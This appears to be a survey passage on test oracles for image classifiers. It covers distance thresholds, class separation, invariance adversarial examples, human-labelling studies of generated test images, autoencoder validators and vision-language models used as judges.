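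If the neighbourhoods of different classes are disjoint, all references in range of a test have the same true label, so the any-reference and nearest-reference rules agree whenever the network classifies those references correctly. A network can also, in principle, pass every test. Yang and colleagues prove this by constructing a classifier that gives each input the label of the class with the closest member. At larger thresholds, the average of two close references from different classes would need both labels, so no network can pass every test if the tester compares each test with the image it came from.

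#### How far to trust a minimum

Class separation depends only on the closest pair of images with different labels. SVHN contains one image that appears twice with different labels, which would make its separation zero. Yang and colleagues removed both copies and one very noisy image from the training set of 73,257 and obtained a separation of 0.094. In Restricted ImageNet they found three pairs of duplicates and two other noisy images. The full ImageNet contains many duplicates with conflicting labels, so a tester who measures separation without first looking for them may get no usable threshold.

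Adding data can reduce the minimum distance between samples of different classes but cannot increase it. Yang and colleagues accept that the classes may come closer together than their samples do, but argue that images this close are too rare to appear in the test sets. That is reasonable for predicting accuracy on more photographs of the same kind, but a test generator can produce images that a camera rarely would.

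For some tasks, the separation between classes depends mostly on which images the collectors kept. Mahmood and colleagues made one set of 42,679 ballot images, all either blank or properly filled in. They made a second set by adding 423,703 artificial marks designed to fall close to the border between a mark and a blank. Real ballots do contain ticks, crosses and faint smudges, and the rules for reading them vary from place to place. A threshold based on the first set could seem large, while one based on the second might have to be close to zero.

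A tester can limit the influence of one odd pair by giving each reference its own threshold, half the distance to the nearest reference of another class. If references x and y belong to different classes, each has a threshold of at most ‖x − y‖/2, so the two thresholds add up to at most ‖x − y‖. Their neighbourhoods can therefore touch but not overlap. References far from other classes get larger neighbourhoods.

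### Test distances from class separation

Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, turned half the class separation into a standard test distance. They work on the safety of industrial machinery, where a risk assessment needs an estimate of how often a component fails. Their method has four steps:

1. Find the smallest distance between two images of different classes, and halve it. For CIFAR-10, with the training and test sets together, this gives 0.2118 / 2 = 0.1059, or 27/255.
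2. Measure the network's accuracy on the original test images.
3. Add random noise to each test image, with every amount up to the distance from step 1 equally likely, and measure the accuracy again.
4. Subtract the first accuracy from the second and divide by the first.

A network that is 95 per cent accurate on the originals and 90 per cent on the noisy copies would score (0.90 − 0.95) / 0.95, or about −0.053. A score of zero means that the noise did not change overall accuracy. The score can be positive if the network misclassifies an original but classifies noisy copies of it correctly.

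This distance is useful because it gives a loss of accuracy a clear meaning. The neighbourhoods do not overlap, so some classifier could have kept the original labels throughout them, which is why Siedel and colleagues call the loss avoidable. At exactly half the separation, the neighbourhoods of the closest pair touch, but random noise has practically no chance of landing on the shared point.

Siedel's distance of 27/255 is more than three times the usual CIFAR-10 limit. This is much less worrying for random noise than for an attack, because random changes to 3,072 colour values are very unlikely to form a picture of something else, whereas a search can coordinate the changes. In the experiment by Sharif and colleagues, people mislabelled most photographs after deliberate changes of 0.1, slightly less than Siedel's distance. A threshold that suits one test generator can therefore be much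 too large for another.

### Why disjoint neighbourhoods are not enough

The disjointness rule compares references only with one another. It ignores what people would see in the images between them, which are the images a generator makes.

A simplified version of an example by Tramèr and colleagues shows how the oracle can assign the wrong label under this rule. Suppose that each input consists of two numbers and that its true label is the sign of the first. In the dataset, every positive example is (0.5, 1) and every negative example is (−0.5, −1). The two classes are 2 apart in L-infinity, so the rule allows any threshold below 1. Let the threshold b be 0.9 and take the test input (−0.1, 1). The oracle labels it positive because it is 0.6 from the positive example and 2 from the negative one, but its true label is negative because its first number is below zero.

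A classifier that looks only at the second number would label every example in the dataset correctly and pass every test up to that threshold, but it would have learned a feature that just happens to accompany the true one in the data. Tramèr and colleagues point to a likely case in MNIST. The count of pixels brighter than one half should reveal little about whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is a fairly good clue and remains one under L-infinity changes of 0.4.

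#### Invariance adversarial examples

An ordinary adversarial example changes the network's answer and leaves the true label alone. An invariance adversarial example does the reverse. It is a valid input x′ within the threshold of a correctly classified input x, with

F̂(x′) = F̂(x) but F(x′) ≠ F(x).

The robustness oracle passes the network on every such input.

An earlier version of the same research, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), illustrates the problem with a classifier that gives every input the same label. No change to an input can affect the classifier's output, so it is perfectly robust in the local sense but useless. It would pass every test in range under the 2018 rules, which compare two predictions.

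Jacobsen and colleagues also describe a more realistic case, an MNIST classifier that first turns every pixel with brightness above 0.5 pure white and every other pixel pure black. This makes the classifier very robust in L-infinity, because the first step removes a change of 0.4 to a black pixel. The same step also removes dark grey strokes. In their example, two images that people read as different digits become identical after this step.

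#### What people saw on MNIST

Tramèr and colleagues altered images of digits and asked people to read them, to find out how often the correct label changes within common thresholds. A program altered 100 randomly chosen test images. For each one, it slightly rotated and shifted the training images of other classes to find the closest match, then made the test image resemble that match as far as the threshold allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand, in an editor that enforced the threshold.

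Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70 per cent of the people chose the same new digit. Everyone gave the same answer for 98 of the 100 unaltered images, and more than 90 per cent agreed on the other two.

| Limit on the change | Made by | Share with a changed label |
|---|---|---|
| No change | | 0% |
| L0, about 26 pixels on average when successful | program | 55% |
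| L-infinity, 0.3 | program | 21% |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | program | 37% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | hand | 88% |

Disjointness is not enough, because a threshold of 0.3 satisfies the rule on MNIST and 26 per cent of the handmade images still became other digits. A threshold of 0.4 breaks the rule, since twice 0.4 is more than 0.737, and the share rose to 88 per cent. Raising b by only 0.1 can therefore make the oracle much less reliable.

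These images show that labels can change within the threshold. They come from deliberate attempts to change the label, so the percentages are not error rates for ordinary test suites. However, a generator that searches hard for failures may also produce such changes, even if it isn't designed to.

#### When passing the tests makes a network worse

Tramèr and colleagues then ran several networks on the images whose labels had changed. An ordinary network agreed with the new human label on 33 per cent of the images altered by up to 0.3. A network trained to resist changes of that size agreed on none. Another robust design had a published robust accuracy of 60 per cent at 0.4, the share of images on which it kept the original label under attack, but it agreed with people on only 8 per cent of the altered digits at that limit. Every robust network did worse than the ordinary one, though the samples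 are small.

One network came with a mathematical proof that, for at least 87 per cent of MNIST test images, it gives the correct original label under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that limit, the network gave the original label 96 per cent of the time and agreed with people 63 per cent of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60). It agreed with people on 12 per cent of the 50 handmade images.

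These are the scores to expect from a network that always keeps the original label, since people had changed their minds about 37 and 88 per cent of the images. The proof is correct, but it establishes what the oracle checks rather than what the user needs to know, because at 0.4 keeping the original label is often a mistake.

Even networks trained to resist changes below a smaller threshold of 0.1 were more vulnerable to these images than the ordinary network. Adding slightly rotated and shifted digits to the training data brought the networks closer to human judgement, but those trained to resist large changes still did worse than the ordinary one. Using robustness tests as a training target can therefore make a network less accurate on inputs that the tests misjudge.

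### Photographs at the usual threshold

MNIST digits are unusually simple, and researchers use unusually large distance thresholds for them. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) examines a more typical case, CIFAR-10 with a threshold of 8/255. This is less than a third of the largest threshold that the disjointness rule allows.

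A research team trained a large network on hundreds of millions of images, most of them synthetic. It reached a robust accuracy of 73.71 per cent against AutoAttack, a record in 2024, up from 71.07 per cent. The attack fooled the network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and OpenAI's AI model GPT-4 then labelled the altered versions of those images. The three people also labelled the originals, and marked each answer as high or low confidence.

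The researchers called an altered image valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one rater did so with high confidence. This rule made 1,902 images valid and 727 invalid, so more than a quarter of the network's apparent failures were on images that no longer clearly showed the labelled object. For 39 per cent of the invalid images, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong label, so the attack had apparently turned them into recognisable examples of another class; the rest were ambiguous.

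Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy:

| | All images | Without the invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Images in total | 10,000 | 9,273 |
| Correct under attack | 7,371 | 7,371 |
| Robust accuracy | 73.71% | 79.49% |

The same correction puts a ceiling on the original score. If people could read all 7,371 images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46 per cent. To score 100 per cent on this benchmark, a network would have to give some images labels that people reject. Bartoldson and colleagues also extrapolated from networks of different sizes and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90 per cent however much computing power developers used.

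The count of 727 is somewhat uncertain. The three people all worked on the project, and their average accuracy on the unaltered versions of these photographs appears to have been below 90 per cent, so some of the invalid images may have been hard to recognise before the attack. The attack could also have changed the true label of some of the 7,371 images that the network classified "correctly", which the researchers did not check. Such an image would be an invariance adversarial example but would be counted as a correct classification.

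Removing invalid images raises measured robust accuracy, but another error makes the measurement too high. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, an attack that finds no failure does not prove that none exists, so the measured figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy as defined, and stronger attacks would lower it.

The share of invalid images probably also depends on the network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. A fragile network fails after changes that mean nothing to a person, but a robust one may fail only when the changes start to alter what the image shows. A threshold that gave sound verdicts on an older network can therefore give more false alarms on a more robust successor.

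### Thresholds from human performance

Class separation is easy to compute but does not measure human judgement. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) measured how much change people tolerate, which takes more work. Their principle is that a change that does not affect a person's decision should not affect the system's.

They first needed a scale that worked for several kinds of change, so they defined visual change as 1 minus visual information fidelity, an estimate of how much of the visible information in a picture survives. Changes that people cannot see, or that improve the picture, count as zero. A score near 1 means that almost all the information is gone.

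About 2,000 people recruited online saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and decided whether it showed a car. The researchers applied eight transformations to ImageNet pictures, using 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each transformation, and collected five answers for each image. No participant saw two versions of the same picture. The researchers then sorted the pairs by visual change, smoothed the results, and looked for the point where human performance fell significantly.

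They set two thresholds this way. One marks where people's accuracy drops, and the other where people stop giving the altered picture the same answer as the original. They repeated the experiment for four of the transformations on CIFAR-10.

| Transformation | ImageNet, accuracy | ImageNet, same answer | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | | |
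| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | | |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Red, green and blue levels | 0.82 | 0.67 | | |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | | |

People tolerated far more change than the usual limits on adversarial examples allow, so testing up to these thresholds exposes faults that tiny changes would miss. The thresholds also differ a lot between transformations, even on a scale meant to make them comparable, so a single b for all eight would be too strict for blur or too lenient for colour jitter.

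A threshold measured on one dataset does not apply to another. For JPEG compression, the threshold is 0.94 on ImageNet and 0.60 on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are much smaller. Within ImageNet the thresholds seem stable. Hu and colleagues recalculated the human performance curves from two random subsets, each with 60 per cent of the images, and the curves hardly changed. A tester with a new camera or a new task would have to run a new experiment, but it need not be large. The 5,000 answers for one transformation took 1,000 seconds of viewing time.

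The task was also easy. People can recognize a car in an image that is far too blurred for them to tell a minivan from a jeep, so thresholds for "car or not" are probably too high for ImageNet's full list of 1,000 classes.

#### An average instead of a verdict on each image

Hu and colleagues use their thresholds to judge a network's performance across many images, not to pass or fail single images. They require the network to be at least as accurate on images altered within the threshold as on the originals. For use without labels, they have a second requirement, which is based on comparing how often the network keeps its answer after changes within the threshold with how often it does so after the smallest changes.

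For example, they tested ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on pictures with Gaussian noise. Its accuracy fell by an estimated 0.0045, or less than half a percentage point, with a standard error of 0.0061. To be 95 per cent confident that the true loss was zero or less, they needed

0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 ≤ 0.

The left side is about 0.015, so the network did not meet the requirement. However, the estimated loss is smaller than its standard error, so the result is better evidence of too few tests than of a fault.

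Averaging suits the way the thresholds were found. A threshold of 0.84 for frost means that people's accuracy as a group had not yet dropped. It does not guarantee that the object in a particular picture is still recognisable, so it would be unsafe as b in an ordinary robustness oracle. Visual information fidelity, the scale used for the thresholds, works for changes such as noise, blur and brightness, but not for rotation, and it was not designed to detect that one object has been replaced with another.

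### Reporting a curve

A tester can avoid committing to one threshold by reporting results at every distance. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis and colleagues do this by searching for the smallest change that makes the network err on each image. If d(x) is the size of the smallest such change found for x, the robustness curve is

ρ(b) = the share of images x with d(x) > b.

Accuracy at threshold b is the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly and for which the search found no change of size b or less that causes an error. At b = 0 this is ordinary accuracy, and it falls as b grows. A better search might find smaller changes, so the true curve can lie below the measured one but not above it. Anyone who has the smallest distance found for each input can choose a threshold later without rerunning the tests.

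A single point on the curve can be misleading, because the choice of threshold b can change which of two networks looks more robust. Suppose that network A first fails at a distance of 0.02 on half of its images and at 0.10 on the rest, while network B first fails at 0.05 on all of them. At b = 0.03, A is robust on 50 per cent of images and B on 100 per cent. At b = 0.06, A is still robust on 50 per cent, but B on none.

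Changing the distance threshold can change the ranking of real networks. Scionis and colleagues compared 20 networks on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each. When they varied the L2 threshold on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved by at least five places. When they varied the L-infinity threshold on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two.

They then reduce each curve to one score by dividing the area under it by the area under the best curve that the whole group of networks could form together. This removes the choice of b, but the problem of wrong labels remains. The area extends to the distance at which every network in the group has failed on every image, and that limit doesn't depend on human judgement. If people's labels change at a shorter distance, a network can still raise its score by keeping an answer that is no longer right.

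Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, address this by plotting human performance alongside the network's. They covered the whole scale of visual change from the earlier car study, from an untouched picture to one with no visible information left. In tests with 14 kinds of corruption, 7,718 people sorted pictures into 16 classes after seeing each for 200 milliseconds, giving about 70,000 answers on corrupted pictures and 50,000 on originals.

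The main score compares the two curves:

1 − (area by which the human curve is above the network's) / (area under the human curve).

A network that matches or beats people at every level of corruption scores 1. If the area under the human curve is 0.80 and the area between the curves where people do better is 0.12, the network scores 0.85. A separate score measures how far the network is ahead where it does better, so a lead at one level of corruption does not offset a weakness at another.

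None of the networks matched people in both accuracy and consistency across the whole range of visual change, and the few that did better than people at particular levels did only slightly better. Shen and colleagues also found that the five fixed severities in ImageNet-C left much of that range untested, and that the gap between people and networks was larger than earlier benchmarks had suggested. Different kinds of noise had similar effects on people but not on networks, so one human experiment may serve for several kinds of noise.

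With the human curve, a tester doesn't have to decide exactly where a label stops being fair, because people's accuracy also falls when a picture becomes unreadable, and the network is penalised little for failing too. However, the comparison needs human answers at every level of each corruption, and it covers only changes that the visual scale can measure. For attacks limited by a norm, a tester can at least mark on the robustness curve where people begin to change their answers. On MNIST, the mark would show readers that a network shouldn't get credit for keeping its answer at a distance of 0.4, where people read 88 per cent of the handmade images as another digit.

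## How often generated tests keep their label

A tester who accepts images within a distance limit hopes that each image is still valid, meaning that people can recognise it as one of the task's classes, and that they would put it in the same class as its reference. Heavy static can make a 5 unrecognisable and therefore invalid. A few extra strokes can turn the 5 into a clear 6, which is a valid image with a different label.

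Human labelling has shown that an image's label can change even when the image is altered within a norm limit. Many test generators make larger changes and are built on the assumption that the label stays the same.

### What people saw in 1,080 reported failures

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, tested this assumption on five generators. DeepXplore, which they adapted to test a single network, brightens or darkens a whole image or covers patches of it. DLFuzz adds faint noise. Sinvad changes one number in the short code that a generative network turns into an image. Feature Perturbations, by Dunn and colleagues, alters the activity of an image generator's early layers. DeepJanus converts a digit into a line drawing, moves the points that control its curves, and turns the result back into pixels.

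Each tool made 100 failing tests for a network trained on MNIST and 100 for one trained on SVHN, always starting from a 5. For ImageNet, each tool except DeepJanus, which could not represent a photograph as a drawing, made 20 failing tests that were supposed to show pizza. A test counted as failing if the network labelled it as anything other than "5", or "pizza" for ImageNet.

The researchers then recruited 220 people through a crowdsourcing site, and two of them judged each image independently. For the digits, participants chose one of the ten classes or said that the image did not belong to the domain. For ImageNet, they chose between pizza, the network's answer, "another real-world object" and "no real-world objects". Each survey included one obvious image to catch people who were not paying attention. The researchers discarded any image that only one of the two people found valid.

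Almost all the MNIST images were valid, but some tools changed many of the labels. DLFuzz kept the original label on 99 per cent of its valid images, DeepJanus on 93, DeepXplore on 92, Sinvad on 58 and Feature Perturbations on 54. On SVHN the average fell to 38 per cent, with DeepXplore at 79, DLFuzz at 50, Feature Perturbations at 46, and Sinvad and DeepJanus at 9 each. On ImageNet every tool kept the original label on at least 83 per cent of its valid images.

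These percentages leave out the invalid and disputed images. Converting them back into counts shows what happened to every failure that the tools reported:

| What the two people made of the image | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, original label kept | 362 | 114 | 61 |
| Valid, original label lost | 97 | 182 | 3 |
| Invalid | 19 | 70 | 6 |
| They disagreed about validity | 22 | 134 | 10 |
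| All reported failures | 500 | 500 | 80 |

On SVHN, people confirmed fewer than a quarter of the reported failures. Each of the five tools reported 100 faults, so they would tie in a comparison by number of faults, but the confirmed faults range from 41 for DeepXplore to 4 for DeepJanus. Published comparisons of test generators have often ranked tools by raw fault counts, so a tool can rank higher by turning one digit into another.

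#### Why failures contain so many lost labels

All the images in this study had already made a network "fail", so the percentages apply to reported failures, not to everything a generator makes. The difference matters because a lost label is a common cause of reported failures.

As with mislabelled references, a small share of images that lose their label can account for most of the reported failures when the network is accurate. If a tool changes the true label of 5 per cent of its images, and the network classifies those correctly but misclassifies 2 per cent of the rest, only 28 per cent of the reported failures are real. This falls to 16 per cent if the network misclassifies 1 per cent of the rest.

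Riccio and Tonella recall a similar effect from their earlier work, in which failing inputs were more likely to be invalid when the network under test was good.

#### What the study leaves open

The study measures how often inherited labels are wrong when the total distance from the seed is not limited. It does not give an error rate for an oracle with a strict threshold. According to Riccio and Tonella, the two tools that alter pixels either set no distance limit or limit each change separately, so small changes can add up to a large one. They recommend limiting the total distance from the seed, as the robustness oracle does.

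Half of DLFuzz's valid SVHN images lost their label, which is puzzling because the noise it adds is slight. SVHN photographs are small and blurred, and some include part of a neighbouring house number. The surveys did not measure how well people read the unaltered photographs, so some of these labels may have been in doubt before DLFuzz altered the images.

The study also covers only one class in each dataset. A 5 may be easier or harder to turn into another digit than a 0 or a 1, and a pizza may be unusually easy to recognise. With only 20 ImageNet images per tool, a single image changes the result by at least five percentage points. The ImageNet survey named pizza as one of four options, which may have prompted people to see a pizza.

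### Validators that rebuild the image

Since few testers can hire 220 people, researchers have tried to automate the check. Most automated validators use a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that, like LATTE's, compress an image into a code and rebuild it. They work like this:

1. The tester trains the autoencoder on the same images as the network under test.
2. The autoencoder compresses and rebuilds each generated image.
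3. The validator measures how far the rebuilt image differs from the one that went in. Training teaches the autoencoder to rebuild familiar images well, so a large difference suggests an unfamiliar image.
4. The validator rejects the image if the difference exceeds a cut-off.

A validator's cut-off plays the same role as b in the oracle, and two well-known validators set it differently. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, set it using a second dataset, called the anomaly set, of images the validator should reject. These images must have the same dimensions as the real data but show different things. For MNIST they used Fashion-MNIST, so the validator learns its cut-off by distinguishing digits from clothes. Their method, DAIV, predicts a range of likely values for each pixel rather than a single value, and scores an image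 by its probability under those predictions.

DAIV tries many cut-offs on the two datasets and keeps the one with the highest F-measure,

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of accepted images that belong to the real data, and recall is the share of real data that the validator accepts. Take 1,000 digits and 1,000 pictures of clothes. A lenient cut-off that accepts 950 digits and 100 clothes has a precision of 0.905, a recall of 0.95 and an F-measure of 0.927. A stricter one that accepts 900 digits and 20 clothes scores 0.938, so DAIV would prefer it, even though it turns away twice as many digits.

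SelfOracle, which its developers built for self-driving cars, needs no anomaly set. It records the rebuilding error on every training image and fits a Gamma distribution to the results. This is a standard curve for positive quantities with a long tail of large values. The tester then picks an acceptable false-alarm rate α and solves

P(error > c) = α

for the cut-off c. Riccio and Tonella set α to 0.01 per cent, so that SelfOracle should reject about one ordinary image in 10,000.

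#### Invalid tests and coverage

Dola and colleagues used their validator on tests from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic and found that 42 per cent were invalid on average, and in the worst case all were. Invalid tests also inflated coverage. In a small MNIST network with 52 neurons, 100 valid tests from DeepXplore activated 69.2 per cent of the neurons, and adding 100 invalid ones raised the figure to 80.8 per cent. In an ordinary program, an invalid input usually runs only the error-checking code. A neural network has no such code, so an invalid input passes through the same neurons as a valid one, and any neurons it activates count towards coverage.

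To address this, Dola and colleagues built the validator into the search. At each step, the generator changes the image both to serve the tool's own goal and to raise the autoencoder's score for it.

However, the 42 per cent are tests that an autoencoder rejected, and no person had confirmed that those images were unreadable. The later human study gives reason to doubt that they were. DAIV accepted only 37 of DLFuzz's 100 MNIST digits, while people judged every digit they agreed on to be valid.

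#### Agreement with people

Riccio and Tonella found that, on average, the two validators agreed with the study's human assessors on 78 per cent of images, which they call a good match. SelfOracle's agreement rate was about seven points higher than DAIV's.

That average flatters the validators, because people found most of the images valid. A rule that accepted every image would have agreed with people about 88 per cent of the time, averaged in the same way. It would have beaten both validators on MNIST and SVHN and equalled them on ImageNet, where they did accept everything. Adding up the paper's counts for the individual tools shows how little the validators caught:

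| Dataset | Validator | Invalid images it rejected | Valid images it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DAIV | 0 of 19 | 138 of 459 |
| MNIST | SelfOracle | 0 of 19 | 60 of 459 |
| SVHN | DAIV | 40 of 70 | 78 of 296 |
| SVHN | SelfOracle | 29 of 70 | 47 of 296 |
| ImageNet | each of the two | 0 of 6 | 0 of 64 |

On MNIST, the validators rejected only readable images and accepted all the unreadable ones. The background of an MNIST digit is pure black, so even a little grey noise that doesn't affect readability is unlike the autoencoder's training data. DeepXplore had brightened or darkened some digits until the image was almost uniformly white or black, and an autoencoder can probably reconstruct a blank image easily.

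The validators also confused unfamiliar images with unreadable ones on SVHN. DeepJanus turned the colour photographs into black-and-white outlines, and the validators rejected nearly all of them, including 46 that people could read. On ImageNet the problem is the reverse, because the training photographs are so varied that the autoencoder learns to rebuild almost any patch of texture. It rebuilt some of Sinvad's images that people saw as a jumble. Using photographs of celebrities as the anomaly set for ImageNet did not help DAIV much, because the autoencoder rebuilt many of the faces well too.

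Better training might correct some of this. Riccio and Tonella suggest including slightly noisy images and using information from people about what the pictures mean. But even a perfect validator of this kind would not test the oracle's main assumption, because it does not check which class an image shows. Both validators accepted all 100 of Sinvad's SVHN images. People recognised 90 per cent of them as house numbers, but only 9 per cent of those still showed a 5.

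#### DeepConcolic's post-filter

The released version of DeepConcolic has an optional post-filter that needs no autoencoder. After a test input passes the distance limit, the filter compares it with a sample of the training data by computing its local outlier factor. This factor compares how densely the data are packed around the input with how densely they are packed around its nearest neighbours in the sample. A factor near 1 means the two densities are similar. If the nearest data are several times further away than is usual in that region, the factor is well above 1 and the filter rejects the input.

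By default, the filter measures closeness using cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers and ignores their overall size. The distance between an image and a copy at half the brightness is zero, so this filter would not detect that an image had become too dark to see.

Berthier and colleagues added the filter mainly for data other than images. Their example is a set of 561 measurements computed from a phone's motion sensors, which a network uses to tell walking from sitting or climbing stairs. They argue that any combination of colours makes an admissible image, whereas sensor measurements constrain one another. For instance, an average cannot exceed a maximum, but a generator that changes each number separately might produce a record in which it does. To inspect the result, they plotted 32 of the 561 measurements for 1,768 generated inputs beside those of the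 training data. They noted that experts would want a more advanced check. The tutorial does not compare the filter with human judgement, and the filter, like the autoencoders, cannot detect a changed label.

### Newer image generators

Later studies have used better generators and returned to human judgement. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, compared three kinds of generator within a single search method: a variational autoencoder, a generative adversarial network (GAN) and a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion. A GAN is trained to produce images that a second network classifies as real. Stable Diffusion starts from noise and removes it step by step, following a written description.

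The search starts by making 25 noisy copies of a seed image's code. The generator produces an image from each copy, and the network under test scores the images. The search keeps the ten images for which the expected class has the smallest lead, then recombines and alters their codes to fill the next round. If a round brings no improvement, the noise doubles. The search stops when another class scores higher than the expected one, or after 250 rounds. It keeps each number in the code within the range seen in training but does not limit how far the final image may be from the seed.

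The expected label also comes from a different source than in the 2018 oracle. The autoencoder starts from a real test image with a known label. The GAN and the diffusion model start from random numbers and an instruction to draw something, such as a teddy bear, and that instruction serves as the label. The search drops any seed that the network under test labels differently, which is the only check that the picture shows a teddy bear.

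Two people judged each of the 364 failing tests. Maryam and colleagues avoided automated validators because these don't check the label. The table gives the number of confirmed failures, where people judged that the image was valid and kept its label, for the larger of the two starting amounts of noise.

| Task | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
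| SVHN | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

Over both noise settings, people confirmed 634 of 1,819 failures, or about 35 per cent. The true share may be somewhat higher, because images on which the two people disagreed count as unconfirmed. The most modern generator was the best on photographs and the worst on digits, and SVHN was again the hardest dataset.

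There is only weak evidence that starting with less noise protects the label. With the diffusion model, the smaller setting produced more confirmed failures than the larger one on SVHN (15 of 66) but a smaller share on CIFAR-10 (29 of 78). Maryam and colleagues found no clear sign that the larger setting did harm overall. The setting fixes only the starting noise level, and a search that keeps doubling its noise can end far from the seed in either case.

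#### Screening by distance before asking people

*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* comes closer to the robustness oracle, because its images had to pass limits on both L2 distance and structural similarity before anyone judged them. The study used Mimicry, a tool that blends the code of a seed image with the code of a rival class until the network changes its answer. Two assessors were shown each image with the seed's class and asked whether it was a valid example of that class. A "yes" meant both that the image was valid and that it had kept the seed's label.

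The study varied how far each seed's code moved towards the average code, which makes images more typical and less diverse. If w is the code and w̄ the average, the new code is

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄),

so ψ = 1 leaves the code alone and ψ = 0.5 moves it halfway. For each setting, the assessors judged 25 failing tests:

| Dataset | Accepted at ψ = 1 | Accepted at ψ = 0.6 | Accepted at ψ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
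| MNIST | 44% | 80% | 68% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92% | 96% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52% | 68% | 64% |

Even after the distance check, people rejected about half the failures on CIFAR-10 and more than half on MNIST when the codes were unaltered. The check limits how far the final image can be from the generated image that the search started from, but that starting image may itself have been a poor digit, and an image close to it could be poor too. In one of the paper's examples, people rejected the starting image but accepted a version closer to the average. This may explain why moving the codes towards the average helped, although with 25 images per setting, the difference between 68 and 80 per cent is only three images.

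#### Equal fault counts, unequal tests

Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, include the distance in the search objective. Their tool, HyNeA, generates an image with a diffusion model and then adjusts a small added network so that the system under test gives a chosen wrong answer. It minimises the sum of how far the system is from that wrong answer and how much the pixels have changed. The second term penalises large changes but sets no fixed limit on them.

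On ImageNet, every test from HyNeA and from GIFTbench, the diffusion-based tool from the benchmark by Maryam and colleagues, made the networks fail, so a fault count could not separate the two tools. Twenty respondents then said whether each picture showed an object of the original class. On average, they answered yes for 79 per cent of HyNeA's images, 46 per cent of GIFTbench's and 29 per cent of Mimicry's. HyNeA's images had also changed the least, as measured by a version of structural similarity, which supports the idea that closeness helps to preserve a label.

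The comparison is small. HyNeA and Mimicry each contributed 20 images, and GIFTbench only four, because it covered two of the ten classes. The respondents also often disagreed, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.34, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Weissl and colleagues call this fair agreement.

### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and answers in words. It works without supervision and, unlike an autoencoder, can be asked which class an image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues used one as a fourth rater alongside three people. Test generators have begun to rely entirely on vision-language models.

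*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) describes a tool called Detect, which changes one visual feature of a generated face at a time. When the network under test checks for glasses, Detect gives a separate model the pictures from before and after the change, with a map of the difference, to determine whether the change affects the glasses. If only the eyebrows changed, the old label still applies and the network's answer should stay the same. If the glasses changed, Detect gets a new label from the model instead of keeping the old one. Detect therefore relies on the model where the assumption of a constant label is weakest.

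To check that judgement, Chen and colleagues collected answers from 69 people to 1,069 questions. On relabelling, all but one of the models they tried agreed with people nearly as often as people agreed with one another. The models were worse at judging whether a change was relevant. Chen and colleagues left out the model's judgement of relevance for dog breeds because they did not trust a general-purpose model to make distinctions that need an expert.

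Other recent work with generated images reports the agreement in more detail, and it varies a great deal with the task.

| Study | What the automatic judge decided | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *GenOlympiad* | whether an image passes or fails a question about it | 95.3% of 365 questions |
| *Goldilocks Zone* | whether the original object is present | 74.5% of 699 images |
| *Whose Values Are Generated?* | which of two images expresses a value more strongly | kappa of 0.30 for the best model |

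*GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, compares a model's judgements with the majority view of three people. On 117 questions that called for evidence from the picture, the model matched the majority 68.4 per cent of the time when asked directly, and 91.5 per cent of the time with an added step that grounds the answer in that evidence. Testers who report using a model as a judge should therefore also report how they questioned it.

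Of the three papers, *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) comes closest to the question a test oracle must answer. It uses an automatic detector to check whether images generated to mislead a classifier still show the original object. Seven people viewed about 100 images each and said whether they could see the true object, the thing the classifier had named, both or neither. The detector rejected 99 images in which people saw the true object and passed 79 in which they did not. It agreed with people on another 521, so it passed at most 600 images in total, and people did not see the true object in at least 13 per cent of the images it passed.

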